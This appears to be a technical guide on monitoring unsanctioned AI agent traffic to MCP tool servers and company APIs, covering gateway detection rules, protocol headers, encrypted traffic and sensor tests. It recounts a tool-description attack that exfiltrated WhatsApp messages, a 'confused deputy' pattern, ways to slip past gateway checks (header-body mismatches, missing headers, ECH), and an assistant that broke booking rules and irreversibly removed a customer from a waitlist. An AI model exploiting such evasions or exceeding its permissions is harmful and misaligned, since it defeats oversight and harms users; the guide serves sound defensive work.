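# Monitoring unsanctioned AI agent traffic to public tool servers and enterprise APIs

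## Agents, tool servers and the flows a security team wants to see

Monitoring unsanctioned AI agent traffic means finding the AI agents that reach a company's data, or tools outside the company, by paths the company has not approved. An agent here is software that runs a language model in a loop, where the model chooses actions and tools carry them out. A tool is a program that does something the model cannot do by producing text, such as searching a database or opening a support ticket. A tool call is one request from an agent for a tool to read data or take an action. The result goes back to the model, which chooses the next step.

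Six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom use much the same definition in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They describe an agent as a language model combined with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows, and intended to run without continuous human intervention. Some agents also start sub-agents, so the number of agents in a company can change during a working day.

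Much of the traffic uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the messages agents use to discover and call tools. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the planned date for the next.

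An MCP server is a program that offers tools through MCP. It can be a web service run by a stranger or a small program on an employee's laptop. In *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*, Gerstenhaber and Johnson point out that connecting an agent to one can take a single line of configuration. (Their employer, Cloudflare, sells a product for detecting these connections.) An employee can add that line in a coding assistant such as Claude Code or Cursor without checking whether anyone has approved the server, and the security team may not hear about it.

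### Host, client and server

MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the person uses, and it runs the model's loop. The host creates clients within itself, and each client connects to exactly one server, which provides tools.

The Model Context Protocol documentation uses Visual Studio Code, a code editor, as an example of a host. When a developer connects it to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, the editor creates a client for that connection. If the developer then adds a server that reads local files, the editor creates a second client. The Sentry server runs on Sentry's machines and the file server runs on the developer's laptop, but the model has one combined list of tools and may use tools from either server.

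The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host. This protects users, but it also means that a server's logs usually show the calls it received and not the user request that led to them. An investigator who wants to know why an agent asked for a customer file will often have to look at the host.

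### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks an assistant whether to pack an umbrella for Lisbon, and the assistant has a connection to a weather server.

Before any call, the client requests the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts. The host gives the model this list along with the tools from every other connected server. The model then produces short structured output naming the tool `get_weather` and the argument "Lisbon", but the call has not yet left the host.

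The host intercepts that output and passes it to the right client. The client writes it as a JSON-RPC message, a small structured request that names a method and its arguments:

```json
{
  "id": 7,
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "arguments": { "location": "Lisbon" },
    "name": "get_weather"
  }
}
```

A real request also carries metadata, including the protocol version and the features the client supports. A well-built server authenticates the caller, matches `get_weather` to a function in its code, checks the arguments against the schema and runs the function. That function may query a weather company's database. The server sends back a response with the same number, 7, so the client can match it to the request. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model either answers the employee or chooses another tool.

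Gerstenhaber and Johnson note that the arguments are the worrying part of a call. Here they contain a city, but in another call the same field could contain source code, a customer's details or an instruction to change a live system.

A security team can't treat a completed call as evidence that a person agreed to it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools in MCP as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself. The same specification says that a human "should" always be able to refuse a call but doesn't require it, and the NSA quotes the protocol's own documentation as acknowledging that MCP cannot enforce such principles.

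The July 2026 version also removed the opening handshake and the session identifier, so each request now stands alone (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, gives the model a reference number to send back with later calls. A security team still wants to group the requests that one agent sends to one destination and analyze them as a single flow. The new version doesn't mark where a flow begins or ends, so the team has to assemble it from log entries by user, device, destination and time. Many older clients and servers will presumably keep their sessions for a while, so a company should expect both kinds.

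### Calls that stay on the device and calls that cross the web

The same JSON-RPC message can travel in two standard ways. In the first, stdio, the client starts the server as a subprocess on the same device. The two programs exchange messages, one per line, through standard input and standard output, the text channels that an operating system gives to every program. There is no web address, and the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies no headers, the labelled lines that precede the body of a web request, so a network gateway has nothing to record.

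These local servers are easy to install and quite powerful. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes them as software packages that run under the local user's identity and inherit that user's file system and process environment. Outsiders cannot reach them over the network, which removes one danger but also means that scans for open servers miss them.

Gerstenhaber and Johnson write that local servers never generate network traffic. This is true of the MCP messages, but a local server whose tool reads a company's issue tracker still has to send a request to the tracker. That request leaves the laptop as ordinary web traffic, and the gateway has no MCP message to connect it with.

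The second way is Streamable HTTP. The server runs as an independent process at a single web address, and the client sends each message in a separate HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser makes when it submits a form. The server answers with one JSON object or a stream of events. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), requests also carry a few headers that identify the protocol and the operation.

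When such a request goes to a remote server, a secure web gateway can log it. The gateway is a proxy that lets the company record and filter web traffic from managed devices. Encryption normally hides everything except the rough destination, so reading the tool name or arguments requires TLS inspection, in which the gateway decrypts, examines and re-encrypts the traffic. The address alone is weak evidence of MCP traffic, since MCP requires no particular hostname or path.

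A Streamable HTTP server can also run on a developer's laptop. The specification recommends that a local server accept connections only from the same machine. Calls made within that machine are web requests, but they never pass through the company's gateway.

### An agent calling an ordinary company API

An agent can reach company data without MCP. Many companies run APIs, which let one program send requests to another, and an agent that can execute commands can call these APIs as any script would.

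Take an employee who asks a coding agent for a list of overdue invoices. The model writes a one-line command, the agent runs it, and the company's billing system receives this:

```http
GET /v1/invoices?status=overdue HTTP/1.1
Host: billing.example.com
Authorization: Bearer <employee's access token>
```

The finance team's web page or an old script might send an identical request. The request doesn't use MCP, so it has no tool name or JSON-RPC structure, and an MCP detector will correctly report nothing. To attribute the request to an agent, the security team needs other evidence, such as which process on the laptop opened the connection, which application obtained the token, or whether the same account made four hundred similar requests in a minute.

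### Whether the agent is managed and whether the flow is sanctioned

"Unmanaged agent" describes a piece of software and "unsanctioned traffic" describes one use of it, but security products and policies often treat them as the same problem. A managed agent appears in the organisation's inventory, has a named owner and is subject to the organisation's controls. A flow is unsanctioned if the organisation has not approved its destination, route or purpose.

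A managed agent can produce an unsanctioned flow in several ways. For example, a company may buy a coding assistant, register it and assign it an owner, and a developer may then connect it to an MCP server mentioned in a public code repository. This is shadow MCP, a connection to an MCP server that the organisation has not approved. Microsoft's *MCP09* applies the term to the servers themselves and includes those that staff set up internally without review, such as a demonstration server forgotten after a conference.

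The same developer might connect the assistant directly to an approved server. In companies that run an MCP portal, a single entry point through which agents reach approved MCP servers, this skips the portal's access rules, selection of tools and logs. Gerstenhaber and Johnson call this portal bypass and sensibly distinguish it from shadow MCP, because the remedies differ. A gateway can block an unknown server, but reliably stopping a bypass also requires the approved server to reject direct requests.

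Purpose is the hardest of the three to check. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays a news report about an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The customer knew about the agent and had chosen the destination, but nobody had approved those actions. This was a consumer case, but a company could have the same problem with a properly registered agent, and a list of approved destinations would not reveal it.

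Conversely, an agent that appears in nobody's inventory may use an acceptable destination and route for an acceptable purpose. For example, a contractor signs in to the company's portal from a personal agent, with valid credentials, and reads a document that the contractor is entitled to read. Blocking every unsanctioned flow would not stop this agent, and registering every agent would not end the connection between the coding assistant above and the unknown server.

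Approval can also become outdated. The NSA warns that a server users already trust can often gain new capabilities or new access to data without anyone approving the change.

### Why these flows matter

Data can leave the company without an attack. A tool that summarises a contract has to receive it, and whoever runs the server then has a copy. For this reason, the NSA recommends a local MCP server for private data.

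Agents also tend to work with the privileges of the person who set them up, and companies designed those privileges for people. A senior engineer who is allowed to delete a database will usually stop at an odd result, but an agent with the same login can repeat a plausible mistake thousands of times before anybody notices. The NSA gives the example of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store code. Users grant the server blanket access to act for them, which has let malicious or compromised tools read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related pattern, the "confused deputy", in which an attacker with few rights manipulates an agent that has many. The resulting log entries look legitimate because a trusted identity performed the action.

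Security teams also want to see the text that tools return, because it enters the model's working context and the model may follow it as an instruction. Tool descriptions carry the same risk. In a demonstration that the NSA recounts, researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description induced the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched after its second use, so a review at installation would have found nothing wrong. The demonstration doesn't indicate how often such attacks happen, but it shows why an inventory of approved servers is insufficient, since the private messages came from the trusted server.

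### Four places to look

Gerstenhaber and Johnson write that a company can observe or stop a call at three points: inside the client, on the network and at the server. Account records are a fourth, and for ordinary API calls they may be the only useful one. They are also becoming more useful for MCP because of an extension to the standard, Enterprise-Managed Authorization. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, it lets organisations grant access to MCP servers through their identity provider, the system that handles employee logins. Work on identifying the agent behind a login is unfinished, and *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity among the priorities for coming versions.

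| Place | What a security team can see there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Installed agents, their configuration and local stdio servers; tool names and arguments where the client allows it | Personal devices, agents running in the cloud, and clients the company cannot instrument |
| Network | Remote connections from managed devices, with user and destination; message contents under TLS inspection | Stdio messages, traffic that avoids the gateway, and the contents of anything it does not decrypt |
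| Accounts | Logins, access grants and API activity under each identity, including activity from outside the company network | Calls that need no login, and often whether a person or an agent used the credentials |
| Receiving server | The caller's identity where the server requires a login, the exact arguments and the outcome of each call | Calls to every other server, and the logs of outside servers unless their operators share them |

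## Recognising tool calls in traffic the organisation can decrypt

When a managed laptop opens an encrypted connection to `tools.example.com`, a secure web gateway that performs TLS inspection answers in the server's place with a certificate for that hostname, signed by an authority the company has installed on its devices. The agent's client accepts the certificate and encrypts its request to the gateway, which can read the address, headers and body before forwarding the request to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

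An MCP server can have any web address, so the gateway still has to work out whether the request is MCP. It can look for a telltale word in the URL, an MCP method name in the body, or the headers that MCP clients add.

### Hostnames and paths

Cloudflare's *Detect MCP traffic in Gateway logs*, a tutorial for administrators, starts with a query that searches the gateway's logs for hostnames containing `mcp` and paths containing `/mcp` or `/sse`. The query covers up to 30 days and returns each matching host with the users who contacted it. Because it runs on logs the company already has, it can find connections that employees made before anyone looked for them.

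The query misses any server at an ordinary address such as `https://tools.example.com/api`, which Gerstenhaber and Johnson describe as not uncommon. They have also seen it match unrelated services with `mcp` in their names, though rarely. The patterns accept any text on either side, so `/mcp` also matches `/mcpherson/holiday-photos`, and `/sse` matches any site that streams live updates from a path of that name. Someone should therefore check each destination before blocking it.

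### Method names in the body

Cloudflare's ordinary web rules can't search a request's body, so the tutorial uses data loss prevention (DLP), a scanner that companies usually run to catch card numbers or confidential text leaving the company. The tutorial supplies ten patterns. One matches `"method"`, a colon and `"tools/call"`, with up to five spaces allowed on each side of the colon so that compact and indented JSON both match. Others look for `tools/list`, `resources/read` or `initialize`. These patterns no longer depend on the address, so they match a tool call to `/api` as well as one to `/mcp`.

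According to Cloudflare, the scanner reads only POST requests, and only the first 1,024 bytes of each body. The restriction to POST excludes few tool calls, because Streamable HTTP clients send every JSON-RPC message by POST.

The 1,024-byte limit is more of a problem because JSON doesn't fix the order of fields, so a client that writes long arguments before the method name can push the name out of the scanned portion. MCP's published examples put `method` before `params`, and the scan will match requests from clients that do the same. The limit is a more serious obstacle to finding confidential text in the arguments with the same scan, since most of a contract pasted into a tool call will lie beyond the first 1,024 bytes.

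JSON also allows a backslash before a slash, so a server reads `"tools\/call"` and `"tools/call"` as the same method, but the pattern matches only the second. Some programming languages add the backslash by default, so the pattern can miss a call even when nobody is trying to evade it.

False matches are possible too. The Language Server Protocol, which code editors use to communicate with programming-language tools, also begins with a JSON-RPC method named `initialize`. A developer who uploads a saved MCP message to a bug tracker could match the `tools/call` pattern without having contacted an MCP server.

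Some of the patterns are also out of date. The July 2026 version of MCP dropped `initialize` and the notification that followed it, so two of the ten apply only to older clients. Another matches only the exact field name `"protocolVersion"`, so it misses the new version's longer name, `"io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion"`. Two more look for `sampling/createMessage` and `roots/list`, which servers sent to clients, so a scan of clients' requests shouldn't normally find them. The other five can recognise a new client. They include `tools/call`, so the test still works for tool calls, but a team would do well to add the new methods `server/discover` and `subscriptions/listen`.

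The tutorial's sample code needs checking before use. It applies a Luhn check, the checksum used for payment card numbers, to every pattern, which could suppress every result, depending on how the scanner treats a match without digits. The code meant to create the DLP profile instead sends the blocking rule to the address for gateway rules. A team can test its own setup by sending a harmless `tools/list` request through the gateway and checking that a match appears in the log.

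### The headers, version by version

MCP's headers are more specific evidence, but the headers a client sends depend on its MCP version. The original web transport of November 2024 had no version header, and neither did the first form of Streamable HTTP in March 2025. The version of 18 June 2025 added a requirement for the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

Gerstenhaber and Johnson cite the version of 25 November 2025 for the rule that clients must send this header on every request after initialization. The June edition of Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) already contained the rule, and the November edition (2025) repeats it in the same words. A gateway can therefore expect the header from conforming clients that use either version.

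Both editions exempt the first request, for a practical reason. The client begins by proposing a version, the server replies with the version it will use, and the client puts that version in the header from then on. Before the reply there is no agreed version to state. An opening request looks like this:

```http
POST /api HTTP/1.1
Host: tools.example.com
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "id": 1,
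  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "initialize",
  "params": {
    "capabilities": {},
    "clientInfo": { "name": "desk-assistant", "version": "3.1" },
    "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25"
  }
}
```

The server may return a session identifier, which the client must then repeat in an `Mcp-Session-Id` header. Security teams that write their own rules should look for this header as well, because clients on the March 2025 version don't send the version header but do send a session identifier if the server has issued one.

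The version of 28 July 2026 removed this opening exchange along with the session identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists two new required headers. `Mcp-Method` contains the operation and accompanies every request. `Mcp-Name` contains the name of the tool or prompt, or the address of the resource, when the client uses one. The version header is now compulsory on every POST, so a tool call identifies itself from the start:

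```http
POST /api HTTP/1.1
Host: tools.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_weather
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "id": 7,
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "desk-assistant", "version": "4.0"
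      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
    },
    "arguments": { "location": "Lisbon" },
    "name": "get_weather"
  }
}
```

Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* explains that a gateway previously had to parse the body to determine whether a request listed tools or invoked one. Now it can read the operation from the headers. It still has to decrypt the connection, because TLS encrypts the headers along with the body.

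Rules that search for a particular tool name can miss names with non-ASCII characters, which are sent encoded between the markers `=?base64?` and `?=`. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a rule about the region São Paulo, which silently fails unless the gateway decodes the value first. The region would appear in an optional `Mcp-Param-` header, which a server's operator can request for a chosen argument.

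These optional headers can put sensitive values into logs that a company thought contained only routing information. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced them warns operators against marking passwords or personal information for copying into headers, but an unapproved server's operator has no obligation to the company to follow that advice. Even the ordinary `Mcp-Name` header can contain a full file path when an agent reads a resource.

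The new version also helps identify the software behind a request. Older clients gave their name only in the opening message, whereas new clients should include it in every request body. The name is optional and self-reported, so it is better suited to an inventory than to access control. There are also new conventions for carrying trace identifiers, which programs use to link related operations. Now that sessions are gone, a gateway that reads bodies could group calls by these identifiers when clients supply them.

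### When the headers and the body disagree

A client could put `tools/list` in the header and `tools/call` in the body, so that a gateway records a harmless request while the server runs a tool. Under the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 rules, a server that processes the body must reject such a request, or one missing a required header, with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020, `HeaderMismatch`. Any encoded name must be decoded before the header and body are compared.

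Körbächer notes that the error code was originally -32001 and that some documentation still uses it. He advises matching on -32020. A response containing this code suggests that the destination is an MCP server and that the client is faulty or deceptive.

The rule works only if the receiving server enforces it. An approved server presumably will, but an unapproved one may be badly written or hostile, and a hostile server can accept a mismatch between header and body and run the tool. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* treats the header as a claim for the server to verify. Tigera, which sells gateway software, considers it safe to deny a request on the header alone but recommends parsing the body before allowing a sensitive operation. This advice is sound, and it matters most for unfamiliar servers, because nobody at the organisation knows whether they compare the header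 with the body.

Older versions have no such rule. A client using the November 2025 version could add its own `Mcp-Method` header, and the server would have no reason to check it. The July 2026 specification therefore recommends that intermediaries that enforce policy based on these headers check the version first and reject requests that specify an older version or none.

Körbächer shows how to do this in agentgateway, a proxy he places in front of MCP servers. Rejecting requests that lack an MCP header makes sense there because every request should be MCP. A secure web gateway can't do the same, because it also handles employees' ordinary browsing, almost none of which carries that header. It would do better to use his alternative and send older MCP traffic to a rule that inspects the request body.

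### Five requests put through the tests

The table applies the tests as their makers describe them. The first three requests go to `https://tools.example.com/api`, and the method name falls within the first 1,024 bytes.

| Request | Hostname and path | Body patterns | `MCP-Protocol-Version` header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call from a 2026-07-28 client | Miss | Match on `tools/call` | Match |
| First request from a 2025-11-25 client | Miss | Match on `initialize` | Miss |
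| Later tool call from that client | Miss | Match on `tools/call` | Match |
| Agent's `GET /v1/invoices` request to a billing API | Correctly no match | Correctly no match | Correctly no match |
| Visit to `mcp-tickets.example.com`, a concert promoter's shop | False match | Correctly no match | Correctly no match |

The address test misses all three MCP requests because nothing in their URL identifies the protocol. If the operator had chosen `/mcp` as the path, the test would have caught all three. The concert promoter's shop matches because its initials happen to be MCP.

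The header test misses only the older client's opening request. This matters less for preventing data loss than for building an inventory, because the request contains the client's name, version and capabilities but no tool arguments, and a rule based on the header can stop the client before it calls a tool. For an inventory, the header test does not detect an employee's only attempt to use a server if the connection fails at the first step. If the connection succeeds, an analyst can search the log for earlier requests from the same device to that host and label them afterwards.

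The body test does best on these examples, partly because they are tidy. It would miss either tool call if long arguments came before the method name. It also requires the gateway to scan the bodies of many unrelated requests, whereas a header check takes little processing. Using both seems sensible for now, with the address search kept for old logs and as a source of leads.

All three tests are right to ignore the invoice request, and a security team would have to trace it through accounts and API logs.

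A determined employee could also remove the version header. Servers on the 2025 versions should assume the March 2025 version if they receive no header and can't identify the version another way, so the connection may well keep working. The new version requires servers to reject requests without the header unless they also support clients from before June 2025. The header test is therefore good at finding employees who connect a normal client without asking, but not those who are trying to hide.

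### Detectors built into gateways

In August 2026 Cloudflare built the header test into its gateway. Administrators can write `experimental.is_mcp == true` in a web policy to select requests that the gateway has classified as MCP, and the classification also appears in the HTTP logs. They no longer have to maintain a list of suspicious addresses, and a previously unseen server can match on its first properly labelled request.

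It isn't clear whether the feature recognises an older client's opening message. Gerstenhaber and Johnson write that the value is true if the gateway detects `MCP-Protocol-Version` on an inspected request. Cloudflare's *Gateway* (2026), the product's changelog, says that detection uses protocol-specific headers "and payload characteristics". If those characteristics include the request body, the gateway might also recognise `initialize`. A customer can find out by sending an opening request from an older client and checking the log. The changelog describes the selector as a beta that may change.

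Gerstenhaber and Johnson say Cloudflare developed the detection from patterns in millions of requests, but they don't report how often it misses tool calls or flags other traffic by mistake. The selector returns only yes or no, so a policy that uses it alone can't distinguish a request that lists tools from one that deletes a record, although the new headers contain that information. Gerstenhaber and Johnson write that control over specific tools is coming soon.

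Palo Alto Networks, like Cloudflare, sells security products in this area. Palo Alto Networks' *The New AI Attack Surface* (2025) promoted Cortex Cloud as a way to secure MCP more than a year earlier.

A company with a different gateway may not need a dedicated feature, because many proxies and firewalls can already match on a header. The proposal behind the new headers lists ten web application firewalls that can do this, including those from AWS, Microsoft Azure and F5. However, those products normally protect a company's own servers from incoming requests, while the tool calls discussed here are outgoing.

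For outgoing traffic, a team could write its own rule in Suricata or Zeek, two open-source network traffic analysers. Both can examine HTTP headers, but only if something else decrypts the connection and passes them a readable copy. The rule should ignore case in header names, as HTTP does, and should also look for `Mcp-Session-Id` to catch some older clients.

### How quickly clients are moving to the new version

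The header test improves as more clients adopt the July 2026 version, so its usefulness depends on the pace of adoption. According to the Model Context Protocol release announcement, the official software development kits (SDKs) for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the new version from the first day. The project's main SDKs together had close to half a billion downloads a month, and the TypeScript and Python SDKs had each passed one billion in total.

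These figures show that MCP is popular, but not what share of clients use the new version. One developer's automated build system can download the same kit hundreds of times. CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, notes in its migration guide that upgrading the TypeScript kit doesn't by itself switch a client to the new protocol, so a company could update every package and still see the old opening exchange on its network.

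Mixed traffic is likely to last for some time. The project guarantees at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, and the original 2024 web transport is only now in that period. New clients also have to work with old servers. Cloudflare's agent-building kit first sends a `server/discover` request in the new style and, if the server doesn't support it, starts again with `initialize`.

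This fallback helps the gateway recognise an upgraded client, because the client's first request carries the new headers even if the server is a year out of date. Clients that run in a web browser are an exception, as Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains. Browsers check that another site allows unfamiliar headers before sending them, and servers from 2025 commonly don't allow the new ones. The client then falls back to the old version, so the gateway may never see a request with the new headers.

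A company can measure adoption of the new version on its own network if its gateway records header values. It would count clients by their `MCP-Protocol-Version` value and use the body test to find older clients that don't send the header. Counting requests would be misleading because the new version drops the opening exchange and lets clients reuse a saved list of tools for longer, so an employee's upgraded client could send fewer MCP requests even if the employee uses tools just as much.

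### Traffic these tests never reach

None of the tests applies to MCP messages that stay on the employee's laptop, whether they travel over stdio or Streamable HTTP. MCP also allows custom transports, which needn't use HTTP or its headers.

Devices outside the company's control are another gap. PPC Land, a trade publication about advertising technology, gives the example of an agency analyst who connects a personal assistant to a server for managing ad campaigns. The requests could contain audience definitions, budgets and instructions that change live spending. If the analyst uses an unmanaged laptop, the agency's gateway can't inspect them. The same is true when an AI company hosts the assistant and calls the tool server from its own machines, even if the analyst types the request on a managed laptop.

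Some traffic passes through the gateway but remains encrypted. Companies commonly exempt banking and medical sites from decryption for privacy, as well as applications that stop working when the gateway substitutes its own certificate. Coding agents can easily be among those applications, since command-line programs often use their own list of trusted authorities and reject the company's certificate until someone configures them. If an administrator solves this with a broad exemption, the gateway can't run the header and body tests on the programs most likely to use MCP.

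Port settings can have a similar effect. Web traffic normally uses ports 80 and 443, and until 2025 Cloudflare's gateway applied its HTTP filtering only to those ports. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes a setting, "Inspect on all ports", that extends the filtering to all other ports. An MCP server can listen on any port, so a company that leaves this setting off could miss a connection to port 8080 even if it carries every header the specification requires.

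## What encrypted traffic reveals without decryption

A gateway that forwards a connection without decrypting it can record which device connected to which address, when, and how much data went each way. It can usually also read the opening message of the encrypted connection. It can't read the MCP headers, the method name or the arguments.

### What remains visible

Suppose an agent on a laptop calls a tool at `https://tools.example.com/api`, and the company exempts that host from decryption. Before the agent's client sends any HTTP request, it sends a ClientHello, the first message of a TLS connection. The ClientHello lists the encryption methods the client supports. It normally also names the server, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), so that a machine hosting many sites can present the right certificate. Another field, Application-Layer Protocol Negotiation (ALPN), lists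 the protocols the client offers to use over the connection, such as HTTP/2.

The server name is the most useful of these to a security team, which can compare it with a list of known MCP servers. But an unlisted name as ordinary as `tools.example.com` doesn't show whether the server is an MCP server.

The other fields vary from program to program, and a sensor can turn them into a TLS fingerprint. The older method, JA3, hashes selected fields of the ClientHello. Its successor, JA4, sorts the list of extensions first, so a client that shuffles them still gets the same fingerprint. Sohail (2026), in *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, recorded the JA3 fingerprint of a test client written with httpx, a general-purpose Python library for web requests. The fingerprint had no match in a database of malware-linked fingerprints, but it did show that the traffic came from a program other than a browser.

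A fingerprint can't reliably identify the program that opened a connection. A nightly reporting script and an agent could have the same fingerprint if both were written with httpx, and an agent that operates a real browser would have the browser's fingerprint. To identify the program, the team needs records from the device.

| What a sensor might read | Ordinary TLS 1.3 | TLS 1.3 with Encrypted Client Hello |
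|---|---|---|
| IP addresses and port | Visible | Visible, but many sites may share the address |
| Server name | Visible | Only the provider's public name |
| Protocols the client offers (ALPN) | Visible | The real list can be hidden |
| TLS fingerprint | Visible | Visible, from the outer message |
| Packet sizes, directions and timing | Visible | Visible |
| Path, MCP headers, tool name, arguments | Hidden | Hidden |

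### How Encrypted Client Hello hides the server name

Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) is a TLS extension that hides the server name from anyone watching the connection. It became a published internet standard in March 2026 (RFC Editor, *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, 2026).

*TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, describes how a client can encrypt the name of the server it wants to reach. The hosting provider publishes an encryption key, usually through DNS, the system that translates names into addresses. The client puts the real server name in an inner opening message, encrypts that message with the key, and places it inside an outer opening message with a public name that identifies only the provider. The provider decrypts the inner message and completes the connection to the right site.

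If a large provider hosts `tools.example.com` using Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), the company's gateway can detect a connection to that provider but can't determine from the opening message which of the provider's sites the agent is contacting. This protection depends on sites sharing an address and ECH key, so a tool server with its own address and key remains easy to recognise.

DNS can also reveal the server's name. The client has to look up the server's address before connecting, and a company that runs its own DNS resolver can log the lookup. A client can avoid this by sending encrypted queries to an outside resolver. The Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) field isn't good evidence that a client is hiding the name, because clients without an ECH key may send a dummy version so that real uses don't stand out.

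Rescorla and colleagues mention that companies can turn ECH off on managed devices, if the client software respects that setting, or intercept the connection. An intercepting gateway answers under the provider's public name with the company's own certificate and doesn't need the provider's key. If the client trusts that certificate, it can then try again without ECH; otherwise it fails to connect.

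ECH can also make exemptions from decryption too broad. Gateways commonly use the server name to decide which connections to leave encrypted. If a company exempts a hosting provider's public name for one important application, the exemption could also cover an unknown tool server at the same provider.

### How standard sensors responded to MCP traffic

Many companies already run sensors that check network traffic for malware. Malware often contacts its operator at regular intervals for instructions, which is called beaconing, and an agent that repeatedly calls the same tool server might look similar. If so, the sensors could send the security team many false alarms, though they would at least reveal the agents.

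Sohail tested this on a small bench, using a Python program to generate eleven kinds of synthetic traffic: one imitated a person browsing, one ordinary automated polling, two malware and seven MCP clients. The test used no language model, and a mock MCP server returned replies of 500 to 2,000 bytes. Each kind of traffic ran five times, for 60 seconds each, under three conditions (encrypted, encrypted but decrypted by a proxy, and unencrypted), for a total of 165 runs.

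Suricata, the traffic analyser mentioned earlier, searched the traffic with 44,236 rules from a free collection aimed largely at known malware. No malware or data-theft rule fired in any run. The only alerts were a few for an HTTP anomaly in two of the unencrypted MCP profiles, which Sohail traced to a header missing from the traffic generator. (The reported average is 0.25 alerts per run over five runs. Whole alerts can't produce that average, so there may be a small error in the count.)

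This is decent evidence that ordinary MCP traffic won't trigger a standard malware ruleset, even after decryption. That is unsurprising, since the rules match byte patterns from known malware and an MCP message is a short piece of JSON. The simulated malware produced no alerts either, presumably because it copied the timing of malware but not its content, so the test provides little evidence about how Suricata would treat a harmful tool call. A team looking for agents can't conclude from a lack of Suricata alerts that nobody is using MCP.

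The second sensor, RITA, ignores content and scores how regular the connections between two machines are. It uses the gaps between connections. One of its two measures is the Bowley skewness, which shows how lopsided the gaps are:

$$B = \frac{Q_1 + Q_3 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

Here $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$ are the quartiles of the gaps, with $Q_2$ the median. The other measure is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a gap from the median. If malware contacts its control server about every 60 seconds, with quartiles of 59, 60 and 61 seconds, the skewness is 0 and the deviation is around one second. RITA combines the measures into a score from 0.0 to 1.0, and Sohail cites guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to support acting on scores of 0.8 or higher.

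RITA gave every profile a beacon score of 0.0 under every condition. Sohail concludes that RITA cannot detect MCP traffic, because the uneven pauses while a model is processing make the traffic too irregular to score as a beacon.

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the simulated malware also scored 0.0. One of the malware profiles contacted its server at almost perfectly regular intervals, which is the pattern RITA is designed to find. Sohail explains that each malware run produced fewer than 12 connection records, and that RITA reports 0.0 when it has too few to calculate a score. A zero could mean "not a beacon" or "not enough data".

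The MCP runs probably had the same problem. The faster malware profile sent about ten requests a second, or 600 in a run, but left fewer than 12 connection records, so many requests must have shared a connection. The MCP traffic came from the same generator, and Sohail doesn't report how many connections it made. Irregular pauses can't explain all of the MCP zeros, because one MCP profile sent requests at a steady machine pace and also scored 0.0.

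The explanation looks doubtful even for the profile that does imitate a thinking model. Its gaps follow a lognormal distribution with parameters 1.5 and 0.5. If the unit is seconds, the quartiles are about 3.2, 4.5 and 6.3, and the skewness is about 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is only mildly lopsided. The gaps would average about five seconds, so a 60-second run would contain roughly a dozen requests, even if each one opened a new connection.

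RITA was probably working, since it apparently gave a published recording of malware traffic a score of about 0.85 in a separate calibration run. A better test would run for hours and use the MCP scores only if the simulated malware scored high. Until someone runs such a test, it is an open question whether RITA would flag an agent.

### What traffic classifiers have identified

Researchers have had more success with machine-learning classifiers trained on the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. Two results are especially easy to misread as evidence that a company could use such classifiers to find tool calls.

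*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentPrint, which was built to demonstrate a privacy risk. The study recorded traffic between a user and agents hosted by a provider, using custom versions of ChatGPT. Different activities produce different traffic patterns. When an agent generates an image, for example, there is some text, then a wait, then a large burst of data. AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time slices, counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each slice, and feeds the counts to a neural network.

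AgentPrint identified which of 50 agents a user was contacting with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines precision (the share of identifications that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that are found) and has a maximum of 1. The median score stayed above 0.80 when users could also contact agents outside the 50. But Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts to trigger each agent's characteristic functions, and they assumed that a user talked to one agent at a time, separately from other web activity.

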